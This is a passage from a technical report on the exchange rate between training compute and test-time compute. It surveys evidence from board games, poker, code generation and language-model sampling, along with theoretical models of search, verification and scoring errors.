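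The factor of 100,000, even if correct, covers only training compute, so it is not an exchange rate by itself. If training compute grows in proportion to the number of buckets, the factor represents five orders of magnitude. The rate then depends on how much more compute the search uses than playing straight from the table, and neither amount is in the 2017 paper. If looking up a move takes a microsecond, 20 seconds of search on the same machine uses 7.3 orders of magnitude more compute, and the rate is about 1.5. If the lookup takes a millisecond, the rate is about 0.9. The Hex rate lies between these two values, but the range is wide enough to include many other rates.

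The practical value of search in poker is much clearer. Libratus, which used these methods, beat four leading professionals in 2017 by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Two years before, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program lost to professionals by 91 thousandths. But solving the rest of a poker hand is a different procedure from exploring moves in Go. Brown told the research company Imbue that the ways of using extra inference compute in the two games had been "relatively domain specific", and there is no strong reason to expect such different methods to share a rate.

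### Connect Four and Pentago

The experiment most like the one in Hex is in an appendix to *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022). Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, then varied the test-time compute for Connect Four. They gave all the networks the same compute per move, so a network that needed ten times as much arithmetic per evaluation got a tenth as many simulations.

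Among the smaller networks, larger ones won despite searching less. This advantage disappeared beyond a certain size, which increased with the compute allowed per move. At the highest budgets, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of network size for all but the largest networks. The slope was shallower than when every network ran the same number of simulations, because the smallest networks could run up to a hundred times as many simulations as the largest.

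Neumann and Gros suggest that this pattern may be related to the trade-off in Hex, but they do not calculate a rate, and their data are not ideal for calculating one. They trained these networks until performance stopped improving, long past the point where training gives the most strength for its compute, whereas Jones looked for the combination of training and search that needed the least compute at each rating. For Pentago, they used extra search only to create a reference opponent, which also had a database of perfect moves, so the effect of the search can't be separated from that of the database.

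In their main results, tenfold training compute added about 220 Elo in both games with 300 simulations per move, compared with about 500 in Hex at a fixed 64 nodes. As in Hex, part of this gain comes from test-time compute, because the best network size grows by about 0.62 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of training compute. If the exchange rate were 1.18, tenfold test-time compute would add about 120 Elo and tenfold training compute alone about 145. If tenfold test-time compute added 200 Elo instead, the rate would be only about 0.5.

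### How the games compare with 1.18

No other game here provides an independent measurement that agrees with the Hex rate of 1.18. Alsakka's chess network is the only case with figures for both training and test-time compute. Its rate is about 0.5, with a margin of error wide enough to include the Hex rate. The results for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Leela cannot be converted into a rate because they don't show how much strength extra training compute adds, and the searchless transformer's cannot because its training and test-time compute grew together. The poker result doesn't include the compute used for search, and the Connect Four appendix doesn't include the combinations that use the least compute at equal strength. The closest match to Hex is in the value of search alone, where tenfold compute adds 220 to 270 Elo for AlphaZero and Leela. This would fit an exchange rate of 1.18 only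 if tenfold training compute added about 260 to 320 Elo in chess.

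## Why would training and search trade off log-linearly?

No theory yet predicts the Hex rate of 1.18, or any rate near one, without an assumption that effectively sets the rate in advance. Several theories explain part of the pattern, such as why Elo rises in equal steps with the logarithm of compute, or why training takes so much more compute than a single search. A theory needs to explain why the lines are straight as well as why they have the slope they do, because an equally natural assumption about errors gives curved lines.

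### Products and sums

Suppose performance depends on training compute T and test-time compute I only through the combination

a log T + b log I.

A tenfold cut in training compute lowers this combination by a, and test-time compute must rise by a/b orders of magnitude to restore it. The exchange rate is therefore a/b everywhere, and the iso-performance curves are parallel straight lines on logarithmic axes. Jones's equation for Hex has this form, with a = 300 Elo and b = 250 Elo. The combination equals the logarithm of T^a × I^b, so the two kinds of compute combine by multiplication.

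Now suppose instead that each kind of compute reduces its own share of the error:

E = A·T^(−α) + B·I^(−β).

The first term covers mistakes that come from too little training, and the second covers mistakes that come from too little search. Along an iso-performance curve E stays the same, so any rise in one term must match the fall in the other. Setting the total change to zero gives

r = (α/β) × A·T^(−α) / (B·I^(−β)).

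The exchange rate is the ratio of the exponents times the ratio of training error to search error. It changes along the curve because one error rises as the other falls. The resulting curve is L-shaped. As training compute shrinks, training error rises until it equals E, and below that point even infinite search cannot hold performance steady. As training compute grows, training error approaches zero, and the test-time compute needed levels off at the amount that brings search error down to E.

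The table compares the two forms, starting from a point where training and search contribute equally to the error. Both have a rate of 1 at that point, and the sum has exponents of 0.5.

| Training compute, relative to the start | Test-time compute needed, product | Test-time compute needed, sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | no finite amount |
| 1/3 | 3 | 14 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
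| 100 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The bend is more gradual with smaller exponents. If both are 0.1, the rate falls from 1.7 to 0.66 over two orders of magnitude of training compute, averaging about 1.05. The Hex chart covers a range of about the same length, so a gently curving sum could look like a product in data like Jones's, though the straight line remains the simpler description.

### The random-numbers model

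Jones credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the toy game in which the highest random number wins. If one player's compute buys C₁ draws and the other's buys C₂, every number has the same chance of being the highest. The first player therefore wins with probability

C₁/(C₁ + C₂).

A player with twice the opponent's compute has a two in three chance of winning. Under the Elo formula, the odds of winning are 10^(d/400) for a lead of d points. The odds are C₁/C₂, so d = 400 log₁₀(C₁/C₂), and each tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 400 Elo. The numbers can come from any continuous distribution, because only their order matters.

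Jones suggests that a Hex program might likewise have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the program that picks the better strategy wins. But Jones says the match with Hex may be "serendipity" and hopes to see other games tested. The measured slope in Hex was also steeper, at about 500 Elo rather than 400.

Neumann and Gros's results test the random-numbers model, which requires α = 1 in their power law for playing strength, where α is the Elo gain per order of magnitude of compute divided by 400. The exponent is about 1.3 in Hex but 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, so a player with ten times its opponent's compute wins about 95% of games in Hex but only 78% in the other two. Neumann and Gros also estimate an exponent of about 0.5 for simulated humanoids playing football, though for growth in training data rather than compute. They don't know why Hex differs,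 but mention two possible reasons, the type of game and the shape of the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while they varied only width.

The model might still work if the number of draws grows as a power of compute. An exponent below 1 is easy to interpret, since a program with more compute may keep finding strategies it already has. An exponent above 1 is harder to interpret, but the Hex results may not require one. Taken separately, the gains of 300 Elo from training and 250 from search correspond to exponents of 0.75 and 0.63.

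The original toy game has only one kind of compute, and adding training and test-time compute together doesn't reproduce the measured trade-off. A Hex program rated −500 might have 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and use 10⁹ FLOP on a move. If each FLOP of either kind counted as one draw, a tenfold cut in training would remove 9 × 10¹⁴ draws, and the search would have to grow by a factor of almost a million to replace them, compared with a measured factor of fifteen.

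A different extension does give straight lines. Suppose training improves each candidate move, so that every candidate the network proposes is already the best of T^a random numbers. The search then keeps the best of I^b candidates, which is the best of T^a × I^b random numbers overall. The result depends only on this product, so the exchange rate is a/b. If each FLOP counts as one draw in both training and search, a and b are both 1, and so is the exchange rate.

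This is the simplest way to get a rate near one, but it assumes that training and search have equal exponents, which nothing in Hex requires. The model also assumes that the search always recognises the best candidate. Finally, the model puts no limit on strength. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that strength measured by the odds of winning can rise without limit even though the win rate cannot exceed 100%, but in Hex, perfect play limits strength.

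The model also depends on performance being a contest. In many tasks, the quality of the best answer matters rather than whether it beats a rival's, so the distribution of quality matters too. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) studied 5,000 completions of a partial solution to a competition maths problem, each scored by a reward model (a network trained to grade answers). The upper tail of the scores closely followed a normal distribution. The expected best of N normal draws is μ + σE(N), where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and E(N) is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

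Successive tenfold increases in sampling therefore add 1.54, 0.97 and 0.73 standard deviations. If each tenfold increase in training compute raised the mean by the same amount, the exchange rate would be about twice as high between 100 and 1,000 samples as between one and ten. The curve would bend gradually towards the vertical, even with a judge that always picks the best answer.

### Looking further ahead

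Search depth offers a more mechanical explanation. If a program considers m moves in each position, looking one level further ahead multiplies the work by m, so a search D levels deep takes about m^D work. If each level adds the same number of Elo points, strength rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. A Hex program that considered three moves in each position would need to gain about 120 Elo per level to produce the observed 250 Elo per tenfold increase in search.

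The argument assumes a constant gain per level, but planning theory can derive something similar in problems where later rewards count for less. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) surveys planning methods for agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. It explains that an exact search over a fixed horizon guarantees a smaller error than the rough value estimates computed beforehand. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) includes a bound of this kind for two-player games. It states that after a search of depth D, the error is at most γ^D times the largest error in the original estimates, where γ is the value of a reward one step away as a fraction of the same reward now. The search still relies on the flawed estimates, but it applies them D steps in the future, where their errors count for less.

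This bound leads directly to a product. A search of cost I reaches a depth of log I / log m, so γ^D equals I^(−β) with β = log(1/γ)/log m. If the error of the learned estimates falls as T^(−α), the error after the search is at most proportional to

T^(−α) × I^(−β).

The iso-performance curves are then straight, with a rate of α·log m / log(1/γ). But this rate can take almost any value. With ten moves per position and α = 0.1, it is 2.2 if γ is 0.9 and 0.33 if γ is 0.5. In Hex the result comes only at the end of the game, and a win counts the same however long it takes, so γ is 1 and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. Search does help in Hex, so the reason must be something the bound leaves out, such as search reaching positions that the network judges more easily.

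The bound also assumes an exhaustive search, whereas MCTS follows only some of the branches. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, proved a result for a version of MCTS whose exploration rule resembles AlphaGo Zero's more than the textbook rule does. After n simulations from one position, the error is

δε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)),

where ε₀ is the error of the value estimates and δ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. The second term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n. For a tree of fixed depth this is a sum, so it gives an L-shaped curve: more simulations remove the sampling error but leave δε₀ in place. A straight line would require the tree to keep getting deeper as the search grows. AlphaZero's tree does get deeper, but the theorem, which also assumes discounted rewards, doesn't cover that case.

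Training can also be described in terms of depth, because each round of AlphaZero's self-play adds some foresight to the network's weights. If one more level of foresight multiplies training compute by p or search compute by m, the exchange rate is log m / log p, which is one when the two factors are equal. Nobody has measured p, and foresight is not guaranteed to accumulate. In *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) showed that a common way of feeding search results back into training, which updates values only at the leaves of the tree, may fail to converge. They restored the γ^D guarantee by also using the return along the best path to update the positions just below the root.

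### One position or all of them

Jones had expected test-time compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position the program might meet. Researchers call this amortisation, because training does work in advance that many later decisions share. Ross and colleagues similarly contrast planning in advance, which means preparing for an exponentially growing number of possible sequences of events, with planning during play, which deals only with the current situation and a short horizon.

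Amortisation explains the difference in scale well. For the Hex program rated −500, raising training from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP saves about 9.4 × 10⁸ FLOP on each move. The extra training uses as much compute as it saves over almost ten million moves, which makes sense if it improves play in very many positions. But amortisation doesn't determine the exchange rate. If training had to cover a thousand times as many positions and took a thousand times as much compute, every line on the chart would shift sideways by three orders of magnitude but keep its slope.

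Deriving a slope requires a further assumption about how well what is learned in one position generalises to others. Shah and colleagues analyse one extreme case, MCTS combined with nearest-neighbour learning, which estimates the value of a new position from the most similar positions already searched. The number of samples needed to get the error below ε in every position grows roughly as ε^(−(4+d)), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a position. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples, whereas halving the sampling error in a single position takes only four times as many simulations.

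If compute is proportional to the number of samples, the exponents in the sum are α = 1/(4 + d) and β = 1/2. Where training and search contribute equally to the error, the exchange rate is then 2/(4 + d), or 0.4 for one dimension and 0.14 for ten. The rates are low because training has the harder job. Extra training reduces the error so little that a slightly longer search can make up for losing some of it. A neural network can recognise patterns that distant positions share, so it should gain more from training than a nearest-neighbour method does and have a higher rate, but the theorem doesn't show how much higher.

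### Common positions first

Separate research explains why training compute might give steady returns. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* starts from Zipf's law, the observation that the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. The positions in AlphaZero's games follow a similar law. When Neumann and Gros ranked them by frequency, the frequency was roughly proportional to one over the rank raised to a power between 0.8 and 1.0.

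Most of this comes from the game's branching. If players choose at random among m moves on every turn, there are m^D positions after D turns, and each occurs with probability m^(−D). A position's frequency is therefore roughly the inverse of its rank. On a log-log plot of frequency against rank, this idealised tree gives a staircase, where each step is a group of equally common positions. The rules of Connect Four and Pentago smooth the staircase into a nearly straight line, even when the moves are random.

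The quantization model, a theory of language models, treats knowledge as a list of separate tasks that a language model learns from most to least frequent. The loss that remains after training comes from the rarer tasks it hasn't learned. If a task's frequency falls as rank^(−α), with α above 1, the remaining loss falls as n^(−(α − 1)), where n is the number of tasks learned.

The measured exponents for board games are too low for that formula, because α − 1 would be zero or negative. When α is exactly 1, the same reasoning gives a logarithm. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is approximately the natural logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in the number of positions learned covers the same additional share of the positions met in play. This resembles the log-linear gain from training, but it is a gain in coverage, and a program's Elo may not rise in proportion.

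The experiments give stronger evidence that programs learn common positions first than that the frequency of positions is linked to Elo. AlphaZero programs had the lowest loss on the most common positions, even though a conventional solver takes longest to solve them. Changing how randomly the trained programs chose their moves altered both the Zipf exponent and the exponent that describes how fast Elo rises with network size. However, the two exponents did not have the linear relationship that the quantization model predicts, and Neumann and Gros acknowledge that no complete theory connects the frequency of positions to Elo.

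The pattern also fails in some games. In Checkers and in Oware, a board game played with seeds, players remove pieces until few remain, so many games end in the same small set of positions. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. In Oware, they became better at these common endings, which a short search could have handled, and worse at the early positions that decide the game.

All the programs in that study used 300 simulations per move, so it provides no direct evidence about exchanging training for search. It suggests a possible mechanism, because search takes the least compute in the rare, late positions that training reaches last. In a game that lasts L turns with m moves on each, a program that had memorised the m^D positions reached after D turns would only have to search the remaining m^(L−D) continuations. Memorising ten times as many positions would cut the search tenfold,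 which is a rate of exactly one. But someone has to work out the right move in each memorised position, and doing so by exhaustive search would mean solving the whole game. The rate of one therefore applies to stored answers and search, and would apply to training compute only if each answer took the same small amount of compute to learn.

### A model with an exact solution

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a model simple enough that they could calculate the effects of training data and sampling together. The task is linear regression. A "teacher" rule multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and adds the results. The learner sees n examples whose answers include random noise, and from them derives a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible answers to each new question.

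To answer a question, the learner draws k candidates from this distribution. A judge with its own weights scores each candidate higher the closer it is to the judge's own answer. The learner then picks one candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. A temperature setting controls how strongly the scores affect the choice, and at zero the learner always picks the highest-scoring candidate. Performance is measured by the chosen candidate's average squared distance from the teacher's noiseless answer.

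When the judge has exactly the teacher's weights and the temperature is zero, the error falls as 1/k². The reason is that the closest of k random draws typically lies at a distance proportional to 1/k from the target, and the error is the square of that distance. The effect of more training data depends on a quantity

q = W·d²σ² / (n²γ⁴),

where W is the average squared weight of the teacher, σ is the size of the noise, and γ is now the width of the range of weights that the learner considers plausible before seeing any data. (This formula assumes inputs with a variance of 1.) With plenty of data, the two derivatives are

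∂ log(error)/∂ log k = −2

∂ log(error)/∂ log n = −2q/(1 − 2q).

If training compute is proportional to n and test-time compute to k, dividing the second derivative by the first gives an exchange rate of q/(1 − 2q). Several of Halder and Pehlevan's charts use ten inputs and 10,000 examples, with other constants that make both q and the exchange rate about 0.04. At that point, the learner could make up for losing half its training data by drawing 8% more samples.

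The rate rises as the number of examples falls. It is 0.24 at 5,000 examples and passes through 1 at about 3,500, where the curve is steep. The formula diverges near 2,800 because it assumes a very large number of samples and no longer describes a realistic search.

Sampling does so well in this model partly because a judge with the teacher's weights already has the answer. The learner only has to produce a candidate close to it, and enough random draws will do that even after poor training. Halder and Pehlevan find that extra samples help more than extra data when the judge is accurate, the data are ample, the learner starts with a broad range of plausible weights, and the task has little noise. They use noise as their measure of difficulty, and more of it raises q and makes extra training data more valuable relative to samples.

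Adding training data can also help more than adding samples when the judge's scores only weakly influence the choice. At high temperatures, the main benefit of drawing k samples is proportional to 1 − 1/k, so ten samples provide 90% of it. If the judge is inaccurate enough, the error first falls and then rises as k grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the judge wrongly scores highly. Once the error starts to rise, extra samples cannot replace any training.

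Halder and Pehlevan checked some of these predictions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using language models as both solver and judge. When a weak judge chose among its answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best with a limited number of samples. With a much better judge, the errors of several models fell roughly as a power of k, but the exponent differed from the theory's value of 2. The general version of their theory allows for other exponents, since the error falls more slowly when a model rarely produces answers close to the correct one. These experiments varied the sampling and the judge but not the amount of training, so they don't test the predicted exchange rate.

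### Theories of repeated attempts and reasoning

Most scaling laws for language models have no term for test-time compute. Roberts and colleagues, who fitted a joint law, observe that the standard laws assume a developer will query the model only once. A fitted law can give the slope of the trade-off but doesn't explain it. Two recent theories try to derive the relationship instead.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) also used linear regression, but gave each question its own difficulty and assumed a perfect verifier. The chance that all k attempts fail then falls approximately as k^(−β), where the exponent β depends on training. A poorly trained model makes large errors on moderately difficult questions, so these questions behave like hard ones and extra attempts help little. With more training data, β rises until it reaches a limit set by the questions that are hard for any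 model.

In this theory, while β is still rising, it is roughly proportional to the number of training examples once they are plentiful. Leaving aside smaller effects, the failure rate then depends on the number of examples times log k, so a developer who halves the training data must square the number of attempts to keep the same failure rate. Going from ten attempts to a hundred might be practical, but going from a thousand to a million probably would not be. Once β reaches its limit, further training brings only a constant-factor improvement. Levi therefore recommends training until β stops rising and then spending compute on more attempts.

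Levi saw β rise and level off in an image-labelling task and in a small language model trained on between 10 and 6,309 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. These results support the idea that the exponent changes, and therefore that the exchange rate starts high and falls. But the theory describes a model in which only the final layer learns, and Levi notes that a stronger language model might also change which questions count as hard.

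*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) treats a chain of thought as a walk through a network of skills. A problem requires m skills in a particular order. At each step the model writes ω tokens and has probability s of choosing the right next skill and applying it correctly, so it needs ωm/s tokens on average. With 25 tokens per step, an easy problem that requires five skills, with s = 0.2, takes about 625 tokens, while one that requires a hundred skills, with s = 0.05, takes about 50,000.

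Better training raises s and shortens the chain, but a larger model also uses more compute per token. If a tenfold increase in training compute makes the model 3.2 times larger, then cutting the compute per problem tenfold requires a chain 32 times shorter. For an exchange rate of one, s must therefore rise 32-fold with each tenfold increase in training compute. Since s is a probability, it can't keep rising this fast. Starting from one in a thousand, it would reach one after two such increases.

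The full theory also includes problems of many lengths and difficulties, and lets a model solve a problem with a few advanced skills or with many basic ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues simulated it with round parameter values and compared the results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on a mathematics competition. The simulated iso-performance curves were "approximately log-linear", as in Hex. Averaging over a mixture of problems probably helps to straighten the curves, since each problem becomes solvable at a different amount of compute. The simulated slope depends on the chosen parameters and mixture of problems, so a different set of tasks could give a different exchange rate for the same model.

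## How does the rate depend on the technique and on checking answers?

A single model can have several exchange rates, because there are many ways to use extra test-time compute and some replace more training than others. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), a survey by Villalobos and Atkinson for Epoch AI, was the first attempt to compare them. Besides search, sampling and chain of thought, it covers two techniques that save test-time compute but require more training or weaken the model. These are overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute, and pruning, which means deleting the parameters that contribute least to a trained model.

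Epoch AI later reprinted the results in its analysis of how to split a compute budget. Dividing the span in test-time compute by the span in training compute gives the average exchange rate for each technique:

| Technique | Largest span in training compute (OOM) | Largest span in test-time compute (OOM) | Average exchange rate | Span as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.58 | No change |
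| MCTS | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Drops to zero near perfect performance |
| Pruning | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | Grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | Grows |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | No change |
| Chain of thought | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unknown |

The table gives no rate for chain of thought because models in 2023 usually either used it or didn't, so Villalobos and Atkinson could not vary the amount and trace a curve. For the other techniques, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes from about four times to a hundred times as much test-time compute. Repeated sampling, when checking answers takes little compute, has the worst rate in the table but by far the longest span.

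### Where a span ends

Villalobos and Atkinson consider an exchange efficient as long as the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1. Here, the span is the part of the iso-performance curve where the exchange rate is between 1/6 and 6.

Overtraining shows what this cutoff does. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 gives a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, as

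L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. Near the cheapest combination of N and D, a slightly smaller model trained on slightly more data reaches the same loss for almost the same training compute. The saving in test-time compute is nearly free there, so the exchange rate is very high. As the model shrinks further, the data needed to compensate grows steeply and the rate falls.

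As the rate falls from 6 to 1/6, the model becomes about 5 times smaller and needs about 80 times as much data. This cuts test-time compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude and raises training compute sixteenfold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, matching the survey's figures. The average rate over this range is 0.58, but the rate itself changes by a factor of 36. Beyond the cutoff, the trade-off worsens quickly, and cutting test-time compute by a full order of magnitude takes about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

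The cutoff also pulls averages towards one. In the previous section's model, training error and search error add up. If the exponents are 0.25 for training and 0.5 for search, the rate is 0.5 where the two errors are equal, but the average between the cutoffs is 0.87. If the exponents are equal, the average is exactly one whatever their size. The figures near one for MCTS and pruning are therefore weaker evidence for a common rate than they seem.

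### Combining techniques

A developer who uses two techniques can sometimes add their spans. Overtraining reduces the compute for each evaluation of the network, while MCTS changes the number of evaluations, so the savings multiply. Overtraining and pruning don't combine as well, because both reduce the number of parameters, and a small, heavily trained model probably has fewer parameters that pruning can remove.

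Villalobos and Atkinson found at least one pair of techniques whose combined effect equaled the sum of their separate effects, but they regard it as a special case. They estimate that combining techniques can save two to three orders of magnitude in total, since a third technique will usually overlap with one of the first two. The estimate excludes tasks whose answers are easy to check, where the combined span could be six orders of magnitude or more.

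The survey placed GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla near the middle of the combined range because their developers had not used pruning or overtraining, which reduce test-time compute, or search or chain of thought, which increase it.

### Why checking matters

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 50,000 attempts will almost certainly contain a correct answer, but an attempt picked at random still has only a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, won't find the correct one either. Without a verifier to identify it, the extra samples don't replace any training compute.

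With a perfect verifier, every additional sample raises the chance of success. Bradley Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often rises log-linearly with the number of samples over four orders of magnitude. How much of that improvement a user gets depends on the quality of the verifier.

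AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, used the one or two example tests that come with each problem as a useful but incomplete verifier. Contest organisers judge submissions on a larger hidden set of tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated up to a million programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest.

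The example tests removed more than 99% of the programs but often left thousands. If a fraction p of samples are correct and a fraction f are wrong but pass the example tests, then correct programs make up p/(p + f) of the survivors, however many samples the model draws. For the largest AlphaCode model, about 0.73% of samples passed the example tests on an average problem. If one sample in 100,000 were correct at that pass rate, about one survivor in 730 would be correct, and ten survivors picked at random would include a correct one 1.4% of the time. The model would have ten survivors after about 1,400 samples, and drawing more would not improve those odds. A perfect verifier, by contrast, would almost certainly find a correct program among a million samples.

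Across many problems, the solve rate keeps rising, because the pass rate varies greatly and on some problems very few programs survive. Li and colleagues also improved the selection by training another model to write new test inputs, grouping the surviving programs by their outputs, and submitting one program from each group. They started with the largest group because correct programs tend to produce the same outputs, while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

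| Samples per problem | 1 billion parameters | 9 billion | 41 billion | 41 billion, with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Selecting answers by grouping let the largest model solve as many problems from 100,000 samples as it did from a million without grouping. It would still have solved many more with perfect selection.

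The table also gives a rough estimate of the exchange rate. By the 6ND formula, the 9-billion-parameter model took about 17 times as much training compute as the 1-billion-parameter one. To match the larger model's 16.9%, the smaller model needs about eight times as many samples, but each takes about an eighth of the compute, so the rate is close to zero. To match 22.6%, it needs about 26 times as many samples, which makes the rate 0.4, and at 24.2% the rate is 0.6. Sampling becomes a poorer substitute for training as the target rises, because the curves for weaker models flatten sooner.

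These rates are well below the 1.45 that Villalobos and Atkinson give for AlphaCode. Counting samples instead of compute would give 1.3 at the highest target, so part of the difference may come from which of the two is counted.

Even automated tests can accept wrong answers. Li and colleagues examined programs that had passed every test in their original dataset and found that 62% were wrong, compared with 60% for the benchmark APPS and 30% for HumanEval. Adding generated tests and dropping poorly tested problems cut the rate in their own data to 4%, though another 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow. Drawing more samples raises the chance that a wrong program passes the tests, so a pass@k curve can overstate how many problems sampling solves.

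### When the scores are wrong

Most tasks have no test suite, so a model has to score the candidate answers. Tree search also needs scores for incomplete answers. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode why tree search suits Go better than language. A Go program can determine the value of a position concretely and choose from a limited set of moves. A language model will probably never sample the same next thought twice, so visit counts give a search rule little information. The rule might also favour thoughts that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem.

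Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied how scoring errors affect beam search. A beam search of width k keeps k partial solutions, extends each in k ways, scores all k² candidates and keeps the best k. In their theory, one candidate out of n is correct and its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, but every score includes random noise of size σ. The best of many wrong candidates benefits from lucky noise, which raises its score by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus equals the correct candidate's advantage when the number of candidates reaches

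n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ, 91 when it is three times σ, and 3,000 when it is four times σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a search over many more candidates.

Dalal and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With a reward model trained to score reasoning steps, going from a single sample to a search of width 4 raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 percentage points. When they ran the same search but scored candidates by how predictable the text was to the model that generated it, accuracy changed by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points.

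The theory explains why selecting with a noisy scorer helps little, but random noise alone should not make results worse. As long as Δ is positive, the correct candidate is more likely to be selected than any particular wrong one, so selection does at least as well as a random pick from the same candidates. The losses suggest that the predictability score was systematically higher for some wrong steps than for correct ones, which averaging more scores would not fix.

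A November 2026 paper measures the two kinds of error separately. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had models score their own answers many times. If p is the probability that a particular wrong answer outscores a particular correct one, then

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The squared term is the bias, and the other term is the variance, which measures how often the ordering changes between repetitions. Averaging repeated scores reduces the variance by pushing p towards zero or one. In pairs where p goes to one, averaging more scores makes the model rank the wrong answer first more consistently.

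Variance fell with compute in these experiments, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. The best method scored answers in random groups of four and averaged over several rounds. With 128 candidates in mathematics, code and puzzles, its accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. Once accuracy levels off, more scoring can't replace any training. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate from the trend in variance that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. The two models in these tests were fairly small, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also levelled off, about 9 points below pass@8 on a set of computer tasks.

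Errors can also spread when a model combines its candidates into new answers. With one such method, increasing the pool from 8 candidates to 128 took about 16 times as much compute and lowered accuracy by 6 points. On one coding problem, the share of answers that included calls to an unavailable tool rose from 5.8% initially to 40% after ten rounds. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the pool after each round almost eliminated the mistake. In a preliminary test, other models' scores were less biased than the model's scores of its own answers, so a separate judge may lengthen the span.

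### Which tasks have cheap checks

In the survey, checking is cheap only if the test takes few resources and failures do no harm. Programming contests, for example, penalise wrong submissions, so failures there do harm. When Li and colleagues removed their limit of ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode rose from the top 54% of contestants to the top 49%, but it made about 29 submissions for each problem it solved, up from 2.4.

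Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to meet both conditions, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. As of late 2026, two of their examples of checkable work, formal proofs and programs that must pass tests, are major uses of AI. The span of six orders of magnitude therefore matters more than they expected, though the checks are not equally reliable for the two uses.

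A proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the statement it receives, so the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what the mathematician meant. Software tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and a developer may not have the tests that will be used to judge the final work. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 points between pass@1 and pass@5, and Claude Fable 5.1 gains 20.9. To get the full gain, a user needs a check as good as the benchmark's own.

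The poor rate still limits where such a long exchange makes sense. Suppose a developer trains with 10²² FLOP instead of 10²⁵ and raises test-time compute from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ FLOP per problem. The extra test-time compute uses up the saving after about 100,000 problems. The exchange therefore saves compute overall for proving a few hundred theorems, but not for running a widely used coding assistant.

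### Gains measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) express the same idea as a compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C, add an improvement, and estimate the training compute C′ that would give the same performance without the improvement. The gain is C′/C. This measure expresses gains from techniques tested on different benchmarks in the same unit, and researchers now also apply it to reasoning training.

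Most of the techniques reviewed improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and many matched more than a 20-fold increase, though these estimates come from other researchers' published results and vary widely by task. Some gains need little or no extra test-time compute. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks with one-twentieth of the training compute. Such a gain comes from a better method, not from exchanging training compute for test-time compute.

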